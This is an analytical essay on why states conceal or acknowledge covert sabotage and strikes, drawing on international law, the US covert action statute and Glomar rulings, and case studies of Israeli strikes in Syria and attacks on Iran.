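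The physical disguise therefore seems to have mattered less than its defenders believed. Reagan never made an open declaration, so we cannot conclude that one would have been equally harmless. By the end of 1986 the Soviet leadership was also planning to leave Afghanistan and had little reason to widen the war.

Cormac and Aldrich draw many of their examples from paramilitary operations, which are the hardest to hide. They accept that other operations may have stayed secret, and those would not appear in a list of failures. Their argument is strongest as a correction to the official doctrine, since governments kept running operations that were apparent but unacknowledged, and sometimes benefited from them.

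### What officials feared from an admission

One set of papers deals directly with the difference between public knowledge and official acknowledgement. In the fall of 1975 President Ford had to decide whether to fight publication of the Church Committee's report on assassination plots. Newspapers had already covered the subject, and Castro had given a visiting American senator a list of two dozen alleged attempts on his life. An options memo that the National Security Archive (2025) published sets out the view of the CIA and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that "official acknowledgement" would have an "appalling and shattering impact in the international community". They thought it would give adversaries leverage and humiliate the country. Ford ticked the option "that no report be published".

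The committee published the report anyway on November 20. It caused a scandal at home, and three months later Ford banned political assassination by executive order. Cuba did not respond with force, and American foreign policy recovered more easily than the memo had predicted. But the plots were ten years old by then, and most of the men who ran them had left office. An admission the morning after an attempt on Castro's life might have had very different consequences.

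The memo is good evidence that senior officials believed an admission mattered even when the facts were public, but not that they were right. The CIA had its own reasons to keep the report secret, and warning of damage to the country is more persuasive than warning of damage to the agency. Officials who write such memos also risk little by exaggerating, because if the president follows their advice, nobody finds out whether the disaster would have happened.

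In the earlier cases too, historians can't tell from the files what Khrushchev would have done if Eisenhower had blamed Dulles, or whether Latin American governments would have behaved differently after an open American invasion of Guatemala. The files do show that Wisner feared circumstantial evidence and that Poindexter meant to shield Reagan. Plausible denial also leaves gaps in the files, because officials who want to protect a president avoid writing things down, and some destroy what they have written.

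The surviving American papers mostly record the attacker's side. Historians can learn more about retaliation from files in which a target's leaders decide how to respond to an attack they have already traced. Soviet-bloc archives have shown that Moscow often knew about Western operations. But to conclude that American silence restrained Moscow, historians would need papers in which Soviet leaders gave that silence as a reason for holding back.

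## Legal texts: what changes when a state admits sabotage

When Nicaragua sued the United States over the mined harbors, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, had to decide how the law treats an unacknowledged campaign of sabotage. It ruled in June 1986. The United States had withdrawn after losing an argument over jurisdiction, so it offered no full defense.

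Sabotage is no more lawful when hidden than when admitted. An admission mostly affects what the target can prove and which justifications the attacker can use. Deeks (2016), in *Intelligence Agencies and International Law*, observes that states have historically treated international legal limits as inapplicable to their intelligence operations. Forcese (2016), in *Pragmatism and Principle*, replies that international law addresses physical acts on another state's territory much more fully than it addresses spying. Sabotage such as blowing up a fuel depot falls into the first category.

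### Self-defense and the missing report

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. Under Article 51, a state may still defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and others may help it. A state that uses force on this basis must immediately report its actions to the Security Council.

A government that admits bombing a rival's weapons plant has to offer a justification, which it could have avoided by staying silent. Self-defense is usually the only one available, and it is often weak because the rival has not attacked yet. Many governments accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, a question the judges in the Nicaragua case left open, but a plant that might produce weapons in two years is hard to describe as one.

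The United States claimed self-defense in the Nicaragua case, saying it was helping El Salvador, where Nicaragua was supplying weapons to rebels. Yet it had never reported its actions to the Security Council. The International Court of Justice could not rule on whether this breached the Charter, because the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction on terms that excluded such treaty claims. The court instead applied customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. Custom does not require a report, but the judges still counted the omission as evidence that the United States had not believed it was acting in self-defense. They noted that American diplomats had once used the same argument against another state.

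The judges held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, which was enough to defeat the American claim even without the missing report. El Salvador had also waited until August 1984 to declare publicly that it was the victim of an armed attack and that it had asked for help, although the American operations had begun in 1981. The judges also found the mining and the raids on oil installations out of proportion to the help the Salvadoran rebels had received.

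A state can't easily plead self-defense for something it denies doing, since the plea normally means admitting the act and claiming a right to do it. In response to Nicaragua's allegations, the United States invoked self-defense in general without listing its operations. The judges took this as recognition that some of the alleged activities were American, but not as a confession to all of them. An attacker that says nothing does not strictly lose its right of self-defense, because the right depends on the facts, but it would have trouble persuading anyone if it first raised the claim years later in court.

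### What counts as proof

In October 1983 raiders attacked the Nicaraguan port of Corinto by air and sea, destroying five oil storage tanks. Nine days later a reporter asked President Reagan whether it was proper for the CIA to help plan such attacks. Reagan defended covert action in general but declined to comment on "specific operations down there". The International Court of Justice held that, given the circumstances, his refusal amounted to admitting that the United States had some role in the raid, but not necessarily that American personnel had taken part directly.

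The unusual context limits what this means for governments that rely on "no comment." Congress was openly debating money for the Contras, and Reagan had just explained why countries need covert action. A bare refusal to comment from a government with no known connection to an attack would prove much less. An outright denial didn't help much either. In May 1984 Reagan said on television that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines, but the judges still found that he had authorized an American agency to lay them.

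The judges were more cautious about press reports. They would not treat even a large number of them as proof of a fact, because widespread reports may all come from one source. Reports could only support other evidence or show that something was public knowledge. The judges gave special weight to statements by senior officials that were unfavorable to the officials' own country. An admission can therefore carry more weight in court than months of press coverage, even if the coverage has already convinced everyone.

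The same court's *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003 shows how much an admission can matter to the target. In April 1988 a mine nearly sank an American frigate, the Samuel B. Roberts, in the Persian Gulf. Iran denied responsibility. The US Navy found other mines in the area with serial numbers matching Iranian ones, and four days after the explosion American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. The United States reported the attack to the Security Council as self-defense. The judges called the evidence against Iran "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and ruled that the United States had not proved its case. If Iran had admitted laying the mine, the United States would not have had difficulty proving Iran's responsibility, though it would still have had to show that the strikes were necessary and proportionate.

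Iran's denial evidently influenced the judges more than it did President Reagan, who retaliated within the week. A state does not need a court to approve its evidence before striking back, nor does it have to publish that evidence. *Out of the Legal Wilderness* (Navarrete and Buchan, 2019) quotes senior American and British government lawyers who maintained that international law creates no duty to reveal the evidence behind an attribution. The British lawyer added that a state need not publicly name its attacker.

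### When an admission creates responsibility

A state is responsible for what its soldiers and spies do on duty, even if they exceed their orders and whether or not it admits their actions. In 1960 the State Department said that nobody in Washington had authorized Powers's U-2 flight. Khrushchev found that story politically useful, but it would not have relieved the United States of legal responsibility.

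Proxies are different because a state is not automatically responsible for everything done by a group it supports. In the Nicaragua case, the judges found the United States responsible for attacks by agents it had paid and directed, but not for abuses the Contras committed on their own. To establish responsibility for those abuses, Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations, or that the Contras were completely dependent on it. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) argues that nobody knows what complete dependence means, and that such invented terms help states avoid the rules.

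An admission can change the legal position. Under Article 11 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), conduct that would not otherwise count as a state's becomes its act "if and to the extent that the State acknowledges and adopts the conduct".

The leading example is the American embassy in Tehran, which militants seized in November 1979. Iranian leaders congratulated them. In 1980, the International Court of Justice held that praise alone did not turn the original seizure into an act of the Iranian state. But when Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, decreed that the militants should keep the embassy and the hostages until the United States met Iran's demands, the continuing occupation became an act of the state.

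The sponsor of a militia can therefore applaud an act of sabotage without taking legal responsibility for it, as long as it does not claim the act as its own. This gives sponsors a legal reason to be careful about what they say, even when everyone knows who pays the militia. A government that used its own agents has a much weaker reason, because it is already responsible.

### The limits on countermeasures

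Many acts of sabotage are too minor to count as armed attacks. The target may respond to these with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but that the law excuses because they are meant to make the wrongdoer stop. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and they should be reversible where possible. The target must first call on the wrongdoer to comply and, except in urgent cases, announce what it plans to do.

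An attacker might want to call its sabotage a countermeasure against something its rival did earlier. An explosion would not qualify, since it is forcible and irreversible. Malware that pauses a machine without damaging it might, but the attacker would ordinarily have to give notice and so reveal its role. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion doesn't always have to give notice. If that view prevails, a state could keep a countermeasure secret and still call it lawful.

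Doubt about the culprit also creates a legal risk for the target. If it takes countermeasures against the wrong state, it has itself broken the law, even if the mistake was honest. Allies have even less freedom to respond. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica could take countermeasures for wrongs against them that fell short of an armed attack. The United States could not respond on their behalf, especially not with force.

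### Silence and precedent

A rule of customary law exists when states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they believe the law requires or permits it. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) summarizes these two conditions as "practice accepted as law".

In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice explained how a state's defence of its conduct affects a rule it seems to have broken. If the state says its conduct falls within an existing exception, it reinforces the rule, even if the exception does not actually apply. If it claims a new right and other states agree, the rule may begin to change. The court found no new right to help rebels abroad, although governments had often done so, because those governments had given political reasons and had not claimed that the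 law allowed it.

A state that silently sabotages a rival's laboratory makes no legal claim of either kind. Navarrete and Buchan, who write about peacetime spying, argue that denials and "neither confirm nor deny" stop new legal exceptions from forming. The excuse that an intruder made a mistake has the same effect, as when the Soviet Union said in 1981 that a submarine found aground in Swedish waters had lost its way.

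This may suit an attacker very well. A government with vulnerable laboratories of its own might want to destroy a rival's without endorsing a general right to do so. By staying silent, it avoids setting a legal precedent, but other states that see the sabotage succeed without serious consequences can still try it themselves without a legal justification.

*Black Holes and Open Secrets* (Perina 2015), the most developed account of this trade-off, argues that breaking a rule covertly may damage it less than breaking it openly, because the covert act sets no precedent. But unacknowledged acts also weaken the law. If states keep using force and nobody explains why it is lawful, others may start to doubt that the rules bind anyone.

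Perina also points out that covert action isn't always illegal. Governments have diplomatic and strategic reasons to conceal operations they consider lawful, but then they can't publicly defend their reading of the law. Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)* reproduces Perina's example of an unclaimed strike that kills a suspected terrorist in East Africa. Officials decline to comment, and the reported facts are unclear. Human rights groups and academics condemn the strike as unlawful, and theirs is the only legal argument anyone hears. *Just Security* praises the work but says the harder problem is how to reduce the legal and diplomatic constraints that lead governments to withhold acknowledgment. If a government conceals a strike because its host would otherwise have to expel its forces, arguments about customary law are unlikely to persuade it to acknowledge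 the strike.

Lawyers disagree about why secret acts should be excluded from customary international law. One common argument, which a post at Leiden Security and Global Affairs applies to spying, is that other governments cannot object to acts they do not know about. This justifies excluding real secrets but not open ones, which foreign governments can learn about from the press. Aronsson-Storrier's *Publicity in International Law-Making* therefore separates two requirements that others combine under "publicity". It argues that an act should shape custom directly only if it is publicly known and the state responsible has acknowledged it. The acknowledgment puts other governments on notice that they must object or risk appearing to accept the act.

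Aronsson-Storrier also rejects the assumption that a state that hides an act must think it illegal, because the state may only be trying to protect a trading relationship. A 2000 report by the International Law Association, a scholarly body, said that a secret act, once discovered, probably doesn't count unless the state asserts a legal justification. For Aronsson-Storrier, acknowledgment is enough, although a justification strengthens the claim.

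American officials gave speeches defending drone strikes in general but declined to discuss particular strikes in Pakistan. Aronsson-Storrier notes that this half-admission left other states unsure whether they had to object. When states avoid a debate altogether, experts take it up instead. An international group of legal scholars wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, a widely used guide to the law of cyber operations, partly because governments had said so little about their own. Unacknowledged sabotage can therefore still influence the law indirectly, but the saboteur has less say in the result.

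### What American law requires in private

The American covert action statute governs what a president must tell Congress about operations abroad in which the government means to hide its role. Except in an emergency, the president must sign a finding before such an operation begins, stating that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security.

The president must report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each committee, eight people in all. None of them can veto the operation, though Congress can refuse to fund it.

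A presidential finding may not authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a federal statute, but the law does not mention treaties. Combe (2016) argues that it therefore gives the CIA domestic authority to breach customary international law, as well as treaties that can take effect in American courts only through legislation that Congress has not passed. On this reading, sabotage could be legal under American law even if it violated international law.

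The statute exempts "traditional military activities". The accompanying congressional report describes these as operations under a military commander, connected with current or planned hostilities, where the American role in the overall operation will be apparent or acknowledged. Soldiers who secretly cut an enemy's power lines before an invasion do not need a presidential finding, because the government will soon acknowledge the invasion.

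Congress has loosened the link between acknowledgment and legal category for cyber operations. Warner describes a 2018 law under which clandestine military cyber operations can count as traditional military activity, so the category depends partly on who carries out the operation. CIA officers need a finding to disable a foreign data center with malware. A military cyber unit could do much the same under the defense secretary's authority, with notice going to the armed services committees instead.

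### Glomar and the leaked secret

American lawyers call a refusal to confirm or deny a "Glomar response", after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Newspapers exposed the project the following year. The defense secretary, James Schlesinger, was inclined to acknowledge it, but the CIA director, William Colby, recalled the U-2 affair and advised President Ford not to put Moscow under pressure to respond. Ford said nothing. Moscow made little of the matter in public, but salvaging a wreck from the open ocean is much less provocative than an attack.

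The journalist Harriet Phillippi then used the Freedom of Information Act to request records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press. The agency refused to say whether any existed. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that such a refusal might be lawful, but told the agency to justify it publicly in as much detail as possible.

A leak does not end this protection. Under a test the same court set out in 1990, a person seeking records must point to an earlier official disclosure that matches the information requested and is at least as specific. Even accurate newspaper reports don't count, and neither do retired officers' memoirs. The judges reason that foreign governments may overlook a press story but feel obliged to react to an official statement. They mostly defer to the government's prediction of this and have not tested it.

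Courts sometimes reject implausible deniability. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the agency refused to say whether it had any records about drone strikes, although the president and senior officials had discussed the strikes publicly. The appeals court rejected "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". But the agency only had to concede that it had some records, and it kept almost all of them secret.

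In *New York Times v. CIA* (2020), a different appeals court took a view more favorable to the CIA. President Trump had tweeted about ending "massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The judges found this too ambiguous to count as official acknowledgment of a CIA program, so the agency could keep refusing to confirm or deny it. It seems that a president can discuss a secret program in public without officially acknowledging it.

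These rules govern only what an American agency must disclose, and they do not oblige a foreign government to treat an attack as unproven. If Iran concludes that the CIA wrecked one of its factories, a US court's decision to uphold the agency's Glomar response gives Iran no legal reason to refrain from retaliating.

### What the target avoids by naming nobody

The target also has legal reasons to choose its words carefully. What it says about an event affects which responses it can defend.

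| The target's position | Responses it would support |
|---|---|
| It was an accident | None |
| Unknown people committed sabotage | A criminal investigation |
| A named state broke the law without using force | Protests, expulsions, sanctions and countermeasures |
| A named state used force, but less than an armed attack | The same; on the American view, also force in self-defense |
| A named state carried out an armed attack | Force in self-defense, if necessary and proportionate; allies may join if asked |

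The distinction between the last two rows comes from the Nicaragua judgment, in which the International Court of Justice reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense, so an American president who called a laboratory fire a use of force would find it harder to explain why the country could not hit back.

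NATO members have a further reason for caution. Article 5 of the alliance's treaty commits each of them to assist a member that suffers an armed attack, though each may decide what help is necessary. A government that calls sabotage an armed attack tests whether its allies will honor that commitment. If several decline, the alliance may look weaker than it did before the sabotage. The government can avoid this test by saying that its investigation is continuing.

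According to the International Court of Justice, other states may use force to defend a victim only if the victim itself declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. A target that keeps quiet therefore legally prevents its allies from fighting for it, as well as sparing them embarrassment.

Naming the attacker doesn't force a government to go further, however. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in 2018, British prime minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia had committed "an unlawful use of force" against the United Kingdom. She did not call it an armed attack, and Britain did not invoke NATO's Article 5. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and more than 20 other countries expelled Russians too. States need no special legal justification to expel diplomats, so Britain's allies could show support without agreeing on how to classify the poisoning. Because the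 law did not require May to do more after naming Russia, any pressure to do so was political.

A state that stays vague about sabotage to keep its options open may also weaken its legal case for using force later. International law allows force in self-defense to stop an attack or prevent the next one, but forbids armed reprisals to punish an attack that is over. In the Nicaragua case, the judges held that American action was unnecessary, partly because it began months after El Salvador had beaten back the rebels' main offensive. A government that blamed a fire on faulty wiring for four months and then bombed its rival would have to explain why force had become necessary only now. It would also have to report the bombing to the Security Council as self-defense, and so publicly call the fire an attack by its rival.

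## Case evidence: Israel's unclaimed strikes in Syria

Shortly after midnight on September 6, 2007, eight Israeli jets destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor, which could have produced plutonium for weapons. Israel did not admit the attack for more than ten years. An air strike is harder to disown than sabotage on the ground, so Israel's silence was unlikely to hide much from the Syrian government. Israeli leaders hoped it would make it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

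*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials about the raid on Syria's nuclear reactor. Psychologists who had profiled Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, for the Israeli military argued that he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by claiming credit. Israeli security officials called the leeway that silence would give him a "zone of denial". Assad had also broken his obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, by not reporting the reactor, so he could hardly avenge it without explaining what Israel had bombed. The military, the foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, therefore favored a small attack that would attract little notice.

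Israel did not rely entirely on the theory. According to Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*, Israeli ground forces spent the summer of 2007 preparing for war with Syria, keeping their exercises small to avoid alarming Damascus. Ehud Barak, the defense minister, wanted more time to prepare for retaliation. His opponents suspected that he was really waiting for the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, to fall from power, which Barak denied.

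### What Syria said

Syria used Israel's silence to play down the strike. Its state news agency said that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some ammunition in deserted areas. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had bombed an unused military building, and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". His ambassador to the United Nations continued to insist that Israel had bombed nothing. Meanwhile Syrian crews demolished what was left of the reactor and buried it.

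Israel briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders to say nothing in public. Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. In Washington, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice successfully argued for keeping quiet, partly to protect nuclear talks with North Korea.

The secret leaked anyway. The jets had dropped fuel tanks marked in Hebrew over Turkey, and Israel had to apologize. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said on television that Olmert's government had briefed him on the attack. Within a month the Israeli censor let newspapers report that Israel had struck something in Syria, but not what. Syrians, though, apparently believed their government. Andrew Tabler, a Syria expert who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that they did not believe Assad had secretly built a reactor or that Israel had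 demolished it. Assad therefore faced much less public pressure than the foreign headlines suggest.

On April 24, 2008, American officials described the reactor and named Israel as its attacker. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), one of them said they had waited because Syria would have felt "great pressure to retaliate" if the facts had come out and official sources had confirmed them, but that this risk had since receded. Assad replied that the building had been "a military site under construction", and he did not retaliate. Indirect peace talks between Syria and Israel, which had begun in February, continued until December, when they broke down over Israel's war in Gaza.

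Al-Kibar is good evidence that officials in two governments expected silence to restrain Assad. He did hold back, as they had predicted, but the case is weaker evidence that silence was the reason. Assad would have wanted to hide the reactor whatever Israel said, and he had already stayed out of Israel's 2006 war with the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. His restraint after the American announcement suggests that he could tolerate exposure, at least after seven months. The zone of denial also depended on the target having something to hide, and a government that has lost an ordinary factory has no similar reason to pretend that nothing happened.

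### The admission of 2018

On March 21, 2018, Israel's military censor allowed the Israeli press to report the raid in full, and the military released footage. Netanyahu, by then prime minister, said that the government, the military and the Mossad had prevented Syria from developing a nuclear capability. His intelligence minister called the raid a warning to Iran, as AFP's *Israel admits 2007 Syrian 'nuclear reactor' strike for first time* (2018) reported.

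The timing of Israel's acknowledgment owed much to legal pressure and a book. *What Happened to Israel's Policy of Ambiguity vis-à-vis Syria?* (Even, 2018) explains that the censor could no longer easily defend the ban in Israel's High Court, and that a ministerial committee had approved Olmert's memoirs, which discussed the raid. Even, an analyst at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, objects that Israel took responsibility through the censor's office when the cabinet should have made the decision. He also describes a "credit war" among politicians, some of whose leaks, according to Defense Minister Avigdor Liberman, had damaged national security.

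Syria stayed silent when Israel admitted in 2018 that it had bombed the al-Kibar reactor in 2007. The admission came far too late to be a fair test of whether acknowledgment provokes retaliation, since a decade had passed and Assad was fighting a civil war.

### From convoys to Iranian bases

In January 2013, nearly two years into Syria's civil war, Israeli jets reportedly hit a convoy carrying weapons to Hezbollah. Israel had warned in the preceding days that such transfers would cross a "red line", but it said nothing after the strike. A Reuters report published in The Forward, *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic*, gives several reasons for the silence besides letting Assad save face. It allowed Turkey and Jordan to keep cooperating discreetly with Israel, and Israel avoided having to defend the strike's legality. A former aide to Olmert said of Israel's 2007 raid in Syria that the Syrian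 and Iranian leaderships would get the message, "and that was enough for us".

Israeli leaders gradually admitted the campaign, mostly by giving totals.

| Date | Who spoke | What he admitted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Netanyahu | Dozens of strikes in Syria |
| August 2017 | Amir Eshel, outgoing air force commander | Close to 100 attacks on weapons in five years, some of them outside Syria |
| September 2018 | Israel Katz, intelligence minister | More than 200 attacks in two years |
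| January 11, 2019 | Gadi Eisenkot, outgoing military chief | Thousands of targets |
| January 13, 2019 | Netanyahu | Hundreds of strikes, including one on an Iranian warehouse at Damascus airport two days earlier |

The figures jumped both because the campaign changed and because Israel became more open about it. Eisenkot said that in January 2017 the cabinet had approved a much broader campaign against Iran's own military buildup in Syria. Until then Israel had mostly bombed weapons on their way to Hezbollah.

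Days before he retired, Eisenkot told the *New York Times* that Israel had hit all these targets without taking responsibility or seeking credit. Ynet judged that this general admission did not require an immediate response, presumably because it did not identify a particular attack for Iran to avenge. Two days later, Netanyahu did identify one, naming a building and a date.

Critics attributed the announcements to Netanyahu's election campaign. He faced a vote on April 9, several corruption cases and complaints that he had been soft on Hamas, the issue over which Liberman had resigned. Wermenbol (2019), in *Lifting the veil*, thought he was trying to strengthen his security credentials, but also pointed to President Trump's decision to withdraw American troops from Syria, which gave Israel a reason to warn Iran directly. INSS's *The Campaign against Iran in Syria* (Even, 2019) reasoned that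 if the motive was political, the announcements should stop after the vote. Three years later, *Five Good Years for the Campaign between Wars in Syria* (Valensi and Kaduri, 2022) was again citing "foreign sources" for the strikes, the phrase Israelis use for what their government has not confirmed. So Israel still left strikes unacknowledged, although it had claimed some in between.

### When the other side hit back

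The most serious exchanges between Israel and Syria, Iran or Hezbollah do not fit the idea that admissions provoke retaliation. That idea implies more retaliation after the strikes Israel claimed than after those it left unclaimed.

| Israeli strike | What Israel said about it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 18, 2015: kills an Iranian general and six Hezbollah members near the Golan Heights | Nothing official | Ten days later Hezbollah kills two Israeli soldiers |
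| March 17, 2017: weapons bound for Hezbollah | Admitted within hours | Syria fires anti-aircraft missiles at the jets |
| February 10, 2018: an Iranian drone's control vehicle, then about a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets | Claimed the same day | Syria shoots down an Israeli F-16; Russia urges restraint |
| April 9, 2018: kills seven Iranians at the T4 air base | Nothing official; Russia names Israel | On May 10 Iranian forces fire about 20 rockets at the Golan Heights |
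| May 10, 2018: dozens of Iranian targets | Claimed at once | No immediate Iranian counterattack |
| January 20, 2019: near Damascus airport | Nothing at first | Iranian forces fire a missile at the Golan Heights |
| January 21, 2019: Iranian targets | Announced on Twitter as it happened | Threats |

The three deliberate reprisals, in 2015, 2018 and 2019, each followed a strike that Israel had not officially claimed. The strikes in 2015 and 2018 had killed Iranians or senior Hezbollah men. Hezbollah also bombed an Israeli patrol in January 2016, after an unclaimed strike near Damascus killed Samir Kuntar, a well-known militant. Strikes that destroyed weapons rarely brought a comparable response. Retaliation seems to have depended more on who was killed than on what Israel said about the strike.

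Silence may still have helped after the many strikes on convoys and depots, which the table leaves out because nothing followed them. Israel also had particular reasons for claiming the strikes it did. In March 2017 an Israeli interceptor destroyed one of the Syrian missiles, setting off sirens and scattering debris over Jordan, so the military had to explain what had happened. In February 2018 an F-16 crashed in northern Israel. In both cases Syria fired before Israel admitted the strike, so the fire was not retaliation for the admission. The large strikes of May 2018 and January 2019 were replies to fire on territory Israel holds, and Israel wanted those replies to be known.

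The exchange of January 2019 is the best evidence for the view that boasting is dangerous. On January 16, three days after Netanyahu's remarks, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned Israel not to "play with the lion's tail". Iran fired the missile on January 20. On January 23 Syria's envoy to the United Nations threatened Israel's main airport, and Russia's foreign ministry demanded an end to "arbitrary" strikes. The timing was hard to ignore, according to Even. But an Israeli military spokesperson said Iran had planned the launch months earlier, and Israel had bombed the area around Damascus airport on the day of the launch. Netanyahu's remarks may have influenced the timing, but other factors are enough to explain the launch itself.

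Even's 2019 article also describes a danger to the attacker. Once Israel had announced that it would keep bombing until Iran left, any pause would look like weakness, so Israel might carry out strikes just to show that it still could. Publicity would then put pressure on both sides. He recommended a low profile and fewer attacks. His earlier article distinguished letting journalists publish old facts from making loud declarations with threats, which an enemy might read as a challenge. The quiet admissions of 2016 and 2017 give this distinction some support, since no one visibly responded to them.

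As admissions became more common, retaliation may have increased slightly in absolute terms, but probably not relative to the number of attacks. Hezbollah's two reprisals came during the five years in which Eshel counted close to 100 attacks. In the two years for which Katz counted more than 200, the rockets of May 2018 were the only clear reprisal. The comparison is rough because the two counts overlap and may not define an attack in the same way. Iran's response clearly changed in one respect, as its own forces began to fire from Syria after Israel had begun to kill them.

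### Other reasons for restraint

Even, who favors silence, still thinks Assad held back mainly because he could not risk a war with Israel during a civil war. That is hard to dispute for the years after 2011. The civil war cannot explain Syria's restraint in 2007, but Syria was much weaker than Israel then too. Its government also tended to play down the damage from Israeli strikes, perhaps to reduce the pressure to respond, and it could do that whether or not Israel claimed them.

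Russia had its own reasons to keep the peace. Its air force had been fighting for Assad since 2015, and the Russian and Israeli militaries kept a hotline open to avoid shooting at each other. On February 10, 2018, after the F-16 came down, President Putin called Netanyahu and urged him to avoid escalation, and Israel ended its strikes. Netanyahu was in Moscow on May 9, hours before the next clash. But Moscow did little to protect Israel's deniability, and publicly named Israel after the strike on T4. Its sharpest reaction came in September 2018, when Syrian gunners aiming at Israeli jets shot down a Russian plane and killed all 15 people aboard. Russia blamed Israel and restricted where it could attack. Israel had broken its silence to express sorrow and blame Syria, but the deaths would have angered Moscow even if Israel had said nothing.

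Iran also had reasons to wait. It wanted bases and supply routes in Syria, and an early war would have put both at risk. Wermenbol notes that Iran had no air power there and depended on Syrian air defenses, and that many Iranians still remembered the war with Iraq. At the end of January 2019, after all the Israeli announcements, she called Tehran's reaction "fairly muted". But silence did not always prevent retaliation. In April 2024, Iran attacked Israel directly after an unclaimed strike on its consulate in Damascus.

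All these explanations predict restraint whether or not Israel claimed a strike, and together they account for most of what happened. Israel's silence probably made restraint a little easier for Assad, especially in 2007, but nothing in the Syrian record suggests that silence could hold back a government with both the means and a strong reason to retaliate.

### Open strikes after Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Assad on December 8, 2024. Within days, the Israeli military announced about 480 strikes in 48 hours, which it said had hit most of Syria's strategic weapons. Katz, by then defense minister, said the navy had destroyed the Syrian fleet and called the operation "a great success", according to Krever's *Israel strikes Syria 480 times and seizes territory*. Netanyahu said publicly that he had approved the bombing. Israel also moved troops into Syrian territory beyond the Golan Heights,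 which it could not have denied doing.

In September 2024, while Assad was still in power, Israeli commandos destroyed an Iranian missile factory near Masyaf, in western Syria. The Israeli military publicized its role only in January 2025, after the fall of Assad's government, which might have retaliated.

Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, repeatedly said that he did not want a conflict. Israel then bombed a site near his palace and, in July 2025, the military headquarters in Damascus. Katz posted a video of the second attack with the words "The painful blows have begun". Despite this public humiliation, Syria did not strike back at Israel. The reputation and insult theories predict strong pressure to retaliate in such a case. Whatever pressure there was, Syria had lost much of its heavy weaponry and Sharaa had a state to rebuild.

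The open strikes therefore show that a weak target may hold back even when the attacker acknowledges its strikes. They do not show that silence was pointless earlier, because Israel became open just when it had least to fear from Syria. When an attacker waits to acknowledge strikes until retaliation is unlikely, acknowledgment will look safe in the record even if it would have been risky earlier.

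Israel still left some operations unacknowledged. In August 2025, after Syrians had found an Israeli surveillance device, Israeli commandos reportedly landed by helicopter at al-Kiswah, near Damascus, and stayed for more than two hours. Israel did not confirm the operation, and Katz posted only a cryptic message. Ynet's *Israeli operation in Syria signals return to ambiguity* treats this as a return to the old doctrine. But Israel had been openly bombing government buildings a month earlier, so a new fear of Syrian retaliation is unlikely to explain its silence. A simpler explanation is that it was protecting its intelligence methods.

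The declared strikes continued in 2026. In August Israel bombed a disused air base in northwestern Syria that it accused Turkey of seeking to use, and Katz publicly defended the attack. Syria's government has responded to the strikes and incursions with condemnations, complaints at the United Nations and US-sponsored indirect talks, according to ANHA's *How is Israel’s escalation in southern Syria being addressed?* (2026). Tom Barrack, the American envoy for Syria, called the air base attack an "unnecessary escalation" and suggested that Israel might have meant to provoke a conflict with Turkey, according to Naharnet's *Israel conducts fresh strike in Syria after US criticism* (2026). Katz called his remarks "full of inaccuracies", and Israel struck Syria again that weekend.

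## Case evidence: claimed and unclaimed attacks on Iran

Iran can hit back at Israel, which Syria could seldom do whether or not Israel claimed an attack. Iran has ballistic missiles that reach Israel and American bases in the Gulf, and armed allies in several countries. Israel and the United States have used malware, sabotage, unclaimed air strikes and open war against Iran, so its record allows comparisons that Syria's does not.

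| Date | Act | Attacker's stance | Iran's public account | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | The Stuxnet worm damages centrifuges at Natanz, an enrichment plant | Neither the US nor Israel admits it | Enemy software caused limited problems | No open reprisal; possibly cyberattacks on US banks |
| July 2, 2020 | A blast wrecks a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Israel hints but admits nothing | An "incident", then sabotage seven weeks later | Plans a new hall inside a mountain |
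| November 27, 2020 | Gunfire kills Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist | Israel stays silent | Blames Israel within hours | Enriches uranium to 20 percent |
| April 11, 2021 | An explosion cuts the power at Natanz | Israel is officially silent; its press credits the Mossad | An accident, then "nuclear terrorism" the same day | Enriches to 60 percent within a week |
| April 1, 2024 | An air strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus kills seven Revolutionary Guards | Israel does not admit it | Blames Israel at once | About 300 drones and missiles |
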